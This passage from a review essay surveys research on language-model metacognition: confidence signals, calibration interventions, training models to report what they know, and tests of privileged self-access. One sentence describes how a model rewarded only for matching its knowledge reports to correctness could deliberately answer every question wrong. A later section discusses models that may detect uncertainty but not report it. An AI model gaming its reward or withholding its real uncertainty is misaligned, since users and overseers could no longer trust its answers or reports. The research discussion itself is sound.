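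The threshold had no significant effect on Gemma with GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at the 100% threshold. The result shows that Gemma can follow a threshold rule, but not that it normally does.

The researchers also tried to predict Gemma's behavior from its internal activity just before it answered. This activity predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well, but it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. It also contained something that predicted abstention and that neither kind of confidence explained, but the researchers don't know what it was. The study is strong evidence that models use an internal signal to decide whether to answer, and modest evidence that this signal tracks whether their answers are correct.

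### Mistakes on easy questions

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used a better method to rule out surface difficulty. They chose simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two patches had the higher contrast, and made many images at each level of difficulty. Images at the same level differed only in irrelevant details, such as random noise and small changes in position. They measured confidence as the difference between the two answers' token log probabilities.

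This gap helped predict correctness even among images of equal difficulty, in every combination of model and task analyzed, so it reflected more than the task's difficulty. The models were Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3 Flash. Only Gemini 3 Flash normally reasons before answering.

More surprisingly, signal detection theory predicts that as the task gets easier, confidence should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones. When one patch has much higher contrast than the other, the evidence usually falls far on the correct side of the cut-off, so right answers come with high confidence. If the evidence does fall on the wrong side, it is usually close to the cut-off, so wrong answers come with low confidence. Someone who judged only by how easy the task looked would be just as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

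All but one of the results fit this prediction. On the contrast task, Qwen's gap rose by 8.08 units per unit of stimulus strength for right answers and fell by 1.11 for wrong ones. The exception was Gemma 3 on the same task, where the gap for wrong answers stayed flat.

Qwen and Gemma 3 also showed the pattern when they judged which of two cities had more people, a task similar to the questions in Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory. The control is weaker here because two pairs of cities can have the same population ratio even when one pair is famous and the other obscure, and anyone could predict more mistakes on the obscure pair.

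The same limitation applies to the images, though less obviously. These models always give the same probabilities for the same image, so the differences in confidence at each level of difficulty must come from the images. Some patches may have looked misleading to almost any observer. A second model could test this if it were shown the same images and its confidence were checked to see whether it predicted the first model's mistakes equally well. Without that check, the results show that the models' confidence carries detailed information about correctness, but not that the models have privileged access to it.

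The researchers also told a model to withhold its answer on the contrast task unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of the answers it gave were correct. They describe this as near-optimal, and the model did choose well which answers to keep. On 91.6% of trials, its choice matched a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest gaps, compared with about 78% if it had withheld the same number at random. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also correct, so the model applied a much stricter threshold than 60%.

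The pattern didn't hold on questions about more complex scenes, such as whether an image contains equal numbers of two kinds of object. The gap didn't fall for wrong answers as the images got clearer, though it still helped predict correctness after the researchers accounted for blur. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the theory, because the theory makes no clear prediction when blur removes evidence without favoring either answer.

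### Tracing inflated confidence to its source

These results concern token probability, but most overconfidence tests use stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and partly repeated the work on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three models date from 2024.

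The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Just before a model writes the rating, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. Zhao and colleagues averaged the logits for six high ratings and subtracted the average for six low ones:

$$T = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \text{high}} \ell_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \text{low}} \ell_c$$

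where $\ell_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating $c$. The high ratings ranged from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. A larger $T$ means that the model leans towards a high rating.

The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the transcript with the right one and measured $T$ again. They kept the cases in which $T$ fell sharply, meaning that the model had leaned towards higher confidence in its own wrong answer than in the right one. The question was the same in both versions, so its difficulty couldn't explain the change.

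They next estimated which connections between the model's components produced the difference. They scored each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output between the two versions by the sensitivity of $T$ to the receiving component's input. They then added up the scores for each component to rank the components. The highest-ranked components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

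This calculation is only an approximation, so they checked it by altering the models. Qwen has about 528,000 such connections. Keeping only the 3,000 with the highest scores preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 75% to 79% of $T$. When they altered components one at a time, several that had ranked highly in Llama made no difference.

### What the components respond to

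If these components detected errors, replacing a wrong answer with another wrong one should have a different effect from replacing it with the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Qwen. In their example, the model is asked what Henry Feilden's occupation was and wrongly answers "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in $T$ | Top ten components shared with the main analysis |
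|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The model leaned towards lower confidence whatever the replacement answer was. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model has committed to and are largely insensitive to whether it is correct. This result resembles the higher confidence that models give to answers in their own turn, but position can't explain the difference here because the replacement was also in the model's turn.

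These results come only from cases in which the truth lowered $T$. In other cases the truth raised $T$, and the two groups shared none of their top ten components. Some other part of the model may carry information about correctness, so the same replacements could be used to test this.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the top ten components while the models rated both right and wrong answers. They either replaced each component's activity with a fixed average or subtracted a chosen fraction of the overconfident direction. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, subtracting half of the direction lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. The best setting for Llama lowered its ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

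ECE can fall without the model getting better at recognizing its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When they subtracted 80% of the direction, Qwen's ECE on PopQA was 0.170, which they report as a 65.5% improvement, and its Brier score was also 0.170. Qwen got about 17% of those questions right, so a model that gave a confidence of 0 for every answer would have almost exactly the same scores.

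At the half-strength setting, Qwen's Brier score was 0.130. A constant rating of 17% would have scored 0.141, so Qwen's ratings must still have carried some information. Zhao and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which would show whether the intervention made the ratings more or less informative. Ordinary recalibration, which adjusts the ratings afterward with a formula, lowered ECE more than the best intervention did in all four comparisons.

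The study helps explain the score by showing that a few components can raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right, which is close to what psychologists mean by a response style. On Borsboom and colleagues' view of validity, differences in self-knowledge should cause differences in the score, but at least in these small models, something other than self-knowledge causes much of the score's level.

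### Training a model to know what it knows

If a model's reports about its own knowledge are poor, researchers can try to improve them through training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asks a model a trivia question in one conversation and whether it knows the answer in another, so the model can't see its answer before reporting. The model earns one point for answering correctly and another if its "yes" or "no" matches whether it was correct. If only the match earned a point, a model could get full reward by deliberately answering every question wrong and reporting that it knew none of the answers.

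The method makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the copies that did best. The researchers applied it to five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and compared them with three commercial models from late 2025 that they had not trained this way. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy and error rates.

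| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Difference in $z$-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

Training clearly made Qwen's reports more informative. AUROC, calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", also rose in all three sizes of Qwen. The claim that the small trained model surpassed the commercial ones has weaker support, because it relies on the simple difference in the last column. Fleming and Lau warned against this measure, which can change when a respondent just becomes more inclined to say "yes". GPT-5.2 said "yes" to 93% of the questions and the trained Qwen to 51%.

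The model might also have learned which trivia questions tend to be hard. To test this, the researchers taught a model fictional facts before the confidence training, which used only real trivia. They report that the model became better at recognizing which of the fictional facts it knew. This is some of the best evidence that such training can teach a model to judge its own knowledge, because an outsider could hardly tell from a question about an invented fact whether this model had learned it. Some invented facts may still be easier to learn than others, so a fair test would compare models that had learned different facts.

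### From one format to another

Researchers can also use training to test whether different confidence reports draw on the same ability. A model that can accurately estimate its chance of answering each question correctly can compare those estimates to say which of two questions it is more likely to get right. If training improves the estimates themselves, it should improve both kinds of report.

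In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained models either to rate their confidence in single answers or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Each kind of training improved performance on its own task, including in subjects outside the training data, such as medicine and law, but not on the other task. Models trained on both tasks improved more broadly.

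*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports more encouraging results. Its models learned from separate "yes" or "no" questions, but their improvement carried over to a prompt that let them answer "I don't know", and to languages other than English. These formats are closer to each other than a rating is to a comparison, since in both the model either claims to know a single fact or doesn't. A model could succeed at both by learning when to claim knowledge, without estimating its knowledge precisely enough to rank two questions.

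Cacioli's comparison of models' keep-or-withdraw choices with their ratings also suggests that the format matters, though the questions differed too.

Confidence ratings and comparisons may use the same information even if training on one doesn't improve the other. Gemma's internal activations before it answered predicted both its token probability and its stated confidence, although those two measures were only loosely related. A model could likewise have one internal estimate but need to learn separately how to turn it into a rating and into a comparison. Researchers could test this by training a model on ratings and checking whether its activations then predict correctness better. If only the ratings improved, the training would have changed how the model reports its confidence without improving its internal information about whether its answers are correct.

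## What a claim of machine metacognition would need to show

Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition in models, and they describe an ongoing debate about whether models engage in it or only simulate it. Part of the problem is that people often use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. The table separates four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it.

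| Claim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: stated confidence predicts which answers are right | An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on correctly graded answers | An AUROC near 0.5 on new questions of the same kind |
| Generality: it does so across formats and tasks | Similar results with new subjects, other confidence scales, and choices instead of ratings | Confidence that stops predicting accuracy when only the format or subject changes |
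| Self-access: it draws on information about the model's own processing | Better predictions than an outsider can make, and ratings that follow changes to the model's internal activity | An outsider that does as well even on questions where the two models' results differ, and ratings that ignore changes to internal activity |
| Human-like origin: it arises as human confidence does | Experiments in which the same causes move people's confidence and the model's | A cause that reliably moves people's confidence but leaves the model's unchanged |

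Someone deciding which answers to check only needs the model's confidence to predict its mistakes, and to do so across different kinds of questions if the questions vary. A claim that the model has access to its own internal states needs much more evidence, because an outsider can also make good guesses about the model's mistakes.

### What the question gives away

The simplest test of self-access is to measure how well a predictor does when it sees only the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, using the output of a text encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The encoder had only 22.7 million parameters, far too few to store many facts. With no access to Llama's internal activity, the classifier reached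 an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions.

Some of this success came from the subject of the question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the word "treaty" suggests that its answer is more likely to be wrong. The form of the question also helps, because a question with two options is easier to guess correctly.

On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, a classifier that read Llama's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.89, only 0.06 higher than the question-only classifier. When Seo and colleagues rearranged the data so that the training and test questions covered different subjects, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, and the difference between them doubled to about 0.13. The 0.89 was therefore weaker evidence than the 0.70 that Llama's activity contained information about Llama itself.

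Seo and colleagues treat this difference as the model's awareness of its own state. The difference probably overstates that awareness, because such a small encoder may miss features of a question that a larger outside model would notice.

A question-only classifier also has an unfair advantage over the model because it learns from graded answers. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a simple question-only classifier matched or beat a model's own yes-or-no judgments in three of seven comparisons. On legal questions, its AUROC was 0.66 and Gemini Flash's was 0.47, but Gemini received no grades for its answers. A fair comparison would give both the same graded examples, or give them to neither.

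### A second model as the judge

An outside model is a stricter comparison than a text encoder, because it may answer questions on the subject as accurately as the model it is judging. Philosophers have another reason to want this comparison. Comşa and Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he then correctly reports a fever, his report meets the definition, because the fever helped cause it, even though anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

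Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

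Confidence in an answer can fail the same test. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports that Llama 3 70B, trained to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama's results, was right 78.2% of the time. Qwen had no access to Llama's internal activity, so whatever it used to predict Llama's mistakes was available from outside. Even if Llama's predictions were perfectly calibrated, they would give no reason to think that it had used information only it had.

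Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison, however. Llama gets 78.3% of these exam questions right, so always predicting a right answer would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions. The AUROC would show whether the predictions distinguished the questions Llama gets right from those it gets wrong.

Equal scores don't rule out private information either. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them they are either both right or both wrong. Model A has a private signal that predicts whether its own answers are right with 80% accuracy. Model B predicts its own results perfectly and uses the same predictions for A. Both methods predict A's results correctly 800 times. But on the 200 questions where the models' results differ, A's signal is correct about 160 times and B's predictions are always wrong.

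Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for this pattern in three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Across all questions, classifiers that read a model's own internal activity generally predicted that model's mistakes no better than classifiers that read another model's activity. On questions where the two models' results differed, reading the model's own activity gave a small advantage for facts and none for mathematics. When the researchers added a model with 32 billion parameters to the comparison, the average advantage for facts was never more than about 0.03 AUROC.

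Part of that advantage may come from the choice of questions. As in the example with 1,000 questions, when the two models' results differ, any information the outsider has about its own success is misleading about the other model's success. The outsider could therefore do worse even if the other model's activity contained no private information. But this would require the outsider to have information about its own success, so at least one of the two models would have such information about itself.

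The choice of outsider also matters. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, these models made better predictions than a second model trained on records of the same behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply from other researchers, who argue that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore requires a model to predict itself better than another model with nearly identical knowledge can.

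The outsider can be too similar to the model. An exact copy given the same question would have the same internal activity, so it would do as well as the model even if the model had perfect access to that activity. A better outsider would have the same general ability but have learned different facts.

There also has to be something private to know. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimate this as

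$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between a model's results and the average results of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the data. They tested twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which are recent but no longer the strongest models. For accuracy in different subjects, the estimate was only about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Even perfect self-knowledge could hardly have stood out on that test.

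Most of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests measured behavior, such as giving in to a user's objections, and some of these gave a model much more to know about itself. The models saw the exact test items and predicted how they would behave. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behavior. When the models answered the same questions about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28.

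### Comparing reports with choices and internal states

If a model writes that it is 60% sure and then bets everything on its answer, at least one of the two responses is misleading. One item in Cacioli's test battery allows this comparison. The model judges a claim about the speed of light, rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and then makes the usual choices about whether to keep its answer and whether to bet on it.

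The rating is already in the text when the model makes its choices, so a model that wrote 5 might bet only because betting is consistent with that rating. Agreement between the rating and the bet would be stronger evidence if they came from separate conversations. Researchers could also increase the penalty for losing the bet, which should make a model bet less often without changing its confidence in its answer.

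Even when the two responses come from separate conversations, a cue in the question could affect both. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the question and the visible text the same and changing only the model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind, in which Lindsey (2025) tested a model's introspection by adding a pattern of activity while the model handled a simple query. One such pattern was associated with writing in capital letters.

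Interventions that test confidence need to separate a signal about the answer from an inclination to abstain, which was the difficulty with the steering experiment on Gemma. Researchers could disrupt a model's recall of some facts but not others, then ask how confident it is in each answer. If the model monitors its own recall, its confidence should drop mainly for the disrupted facts. An undisturbed copy of the model would be the ideal outsider for comparison, because it would have the same knowledge and read the same questions but couldn't tell which facts were affected.

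This may be difficult with the strongest models of late 2026, which usually reason at length before answering. Kumaran and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether steering works when the uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning also complicates tests in which a model predicts whether it can solve a problem. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reasoning models often solved the mathematics problem first and then reported whether they could. A person might sensibly do the same, but it doesn't show that the model knew its ability before trying.

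### Failing to detect an error and failing to report it

*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, gives two possible explanations for overconfidence in models. A model that states 95% confidence in a wrong answer may lack metacognition and have no sign that the answer is wrong. Or it may have such a sign but not report it, because it learned in training that people prefer answers that sound confident. The column notes that token probabilities often predict accuracy better than stated confidence does, and suggests that models may recognize uncertainty without expressing it.

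A claim of metacognition would need to show that the model uses the signs of error in its output, because the output can contain signs that researchers can read but the model doesn't use. Similarly, a doctor may recognize an infection from a patient's cough before the patient notices that anything is wrong.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the reasoning that models wrote before judging whether they could answer a question. On the legal questions, a classifier that used these counts and features of the question predicted whether Gemini Flash would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.79, far above the 0.47 for the model's own judgments. The question alone accounted for part of this, but the reasoning clearly added information. This doesn't show that Gemini had detected its likely mistakes but did not report them.

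To show that a model has information it fails to report, researchers would need to find the model using that information elsewhere. For example, it might refuse to bet on an answer that it had rated at 95%. A model can also claim to know less than it does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes a model that correctly answered a question about a brown, fibrous kind of coal. When "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question, the model said that it didn't.

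Some errors may leave nothing to report. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They read each model's confidence from its internal activity, so it never had to write a number. They then compared this confidence with the model's accuracy and with how strongly it favored one option:

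$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 1 if a single option has all the probability and 0 if every option has an equal share.

On medical subjects that hadn't appeared in its training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic questions similar to those in its training, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy.

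Yax and colleagues describe basing confidence on the consistency of answers as first-person metacognition, because the model uses information about its own state. They compare the arithmetic result to third-person metacognition, because the model has learned its track record much as an observer could. Consistency continued to guide confidence in new subjects, while the learned track record applied mainly to questions like those in training. The "first-person" label still needs to be tested against another model, which might be able to predict from a question how consistent the answers will be.

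Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state may not distinguish a false belief from a true one held equally firmly. Training the model to report that state more faithfully wouldn't help with such an error, but a graded record of its past answers might.

### Whether people would meet the standard

People also infer their confidence from cues, as Koriat argued. A test of self-access that disqualified all such inferences would therefore rule out metacognition in people as well as models.

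Self-access requires at least some cues that an outsider lacks, though, not direct sensing or perfect reliability. A person who remembers struggling with a question has one such cue. Song and colleagues ask only that a model do better than an outsider with the same resources. People should face the same comparison, and on some quizzes they might not beat the outsider. That would suggest that they relied on public cues for those quizzes, not that they never have private ones.

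Cash and Oppenheimer argue that models lack cues from experience, and the best version of their argument doesn't depend on whether models have feelings. Anyone can judge a question's difficulty from its topic and wording, so a judgment about oneself is distinctive only if it uses information from one's own attempt. But a model could have that information without feeling anything, and the consistency that Yax and colleagues measured is a plausible candidate for it.

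Researchers already study metacognition in animals without needing to know what the animals feel. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) recounts Hampton's finding that rhesus monkeys can decline to answer when their memory is weak. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, mention rats that wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a decision.

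Steyvers and Peters compare people and models by what they can do, such as express confidence or improve with training, and accept that the mechanisms may differ. There is a good case for this approach because psychologists haven't settled how confidence works in people. Many think it depends on a separate evaluation of a person's first judgment, but others disagree, so it would be unreasonable to require that mechanism in a model.

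Their choice of evidence is more debatable. They call explicit reports of confidence "the true test" for models and treat token probabilities as indirect evidence. In an earlier preprint, Steyvers and Peters were more willing to treat such measures as a sign of metacognition. A written rating matters most to someone who has to decide whether to trust an answer. But training can change what a model writes without changing the information it has about its answers, and a test that requires a written rating could not detect any metacognition in rats.

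A comparison by function can also reveal differences. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback can improve people's calibration, but that there is no evidence it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In models, training can improve both abilities. Steyvers and Peters also caution that Cash and colleagues did not adjust for accuracy when they found similar AUROCs in people and chatbots.

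Cacioli's screen rests on a more practical view, that a test can ignore what produces the signal. People judge a weather forecaster by how often it rains on the days when she says 70%, and they don't need to know how she arrived at that number. This is enough to defend claims about prediction and generality, but it can't support claims of self-access, because a forecaster who copied a colleague's numbers would have the same record as the colleague.

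Michael and colleagues argue that human and model biases can be compared because they share statistical causes. In its strongest form, the argument is that if noisy confidence alone produces the hard-easy effect in people, then a model with noisy confidence has the same effect for the same reason, and it would be unfair to demand a deeper explanation of the model's bias than of the human one. This justifies comparing the biases, but it leaves open whether the noise has the same source in people and models.

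The most specific proposal for a shared source of confidence in people and models is self-consistency. Koriat argued in 2012 that people feel certain when the answers that come to mind agree. Steyvers and Peters point out that researchers estimate a model's confidence in a similar way, by asking it the same question several times and checking how often the answers match. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. The parallel is loose, because that experiment measured how likely people were to repeat an answer, while Yax and colleagues measured how a model spread its probability over the options.

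Researchers could test the proposal with questions that people or models consistently get wrong. Many people may wrongly be sure that New York is further north than Rome, and a model will have its own consistent mistakes. If self-consistency produces confidence in both people and models, each should be most confident in its own consistent mistakes, even when the other finds the question easy. A hint that made their answers less consistent should also lower their confidence, even if their accuracy stayed the same.
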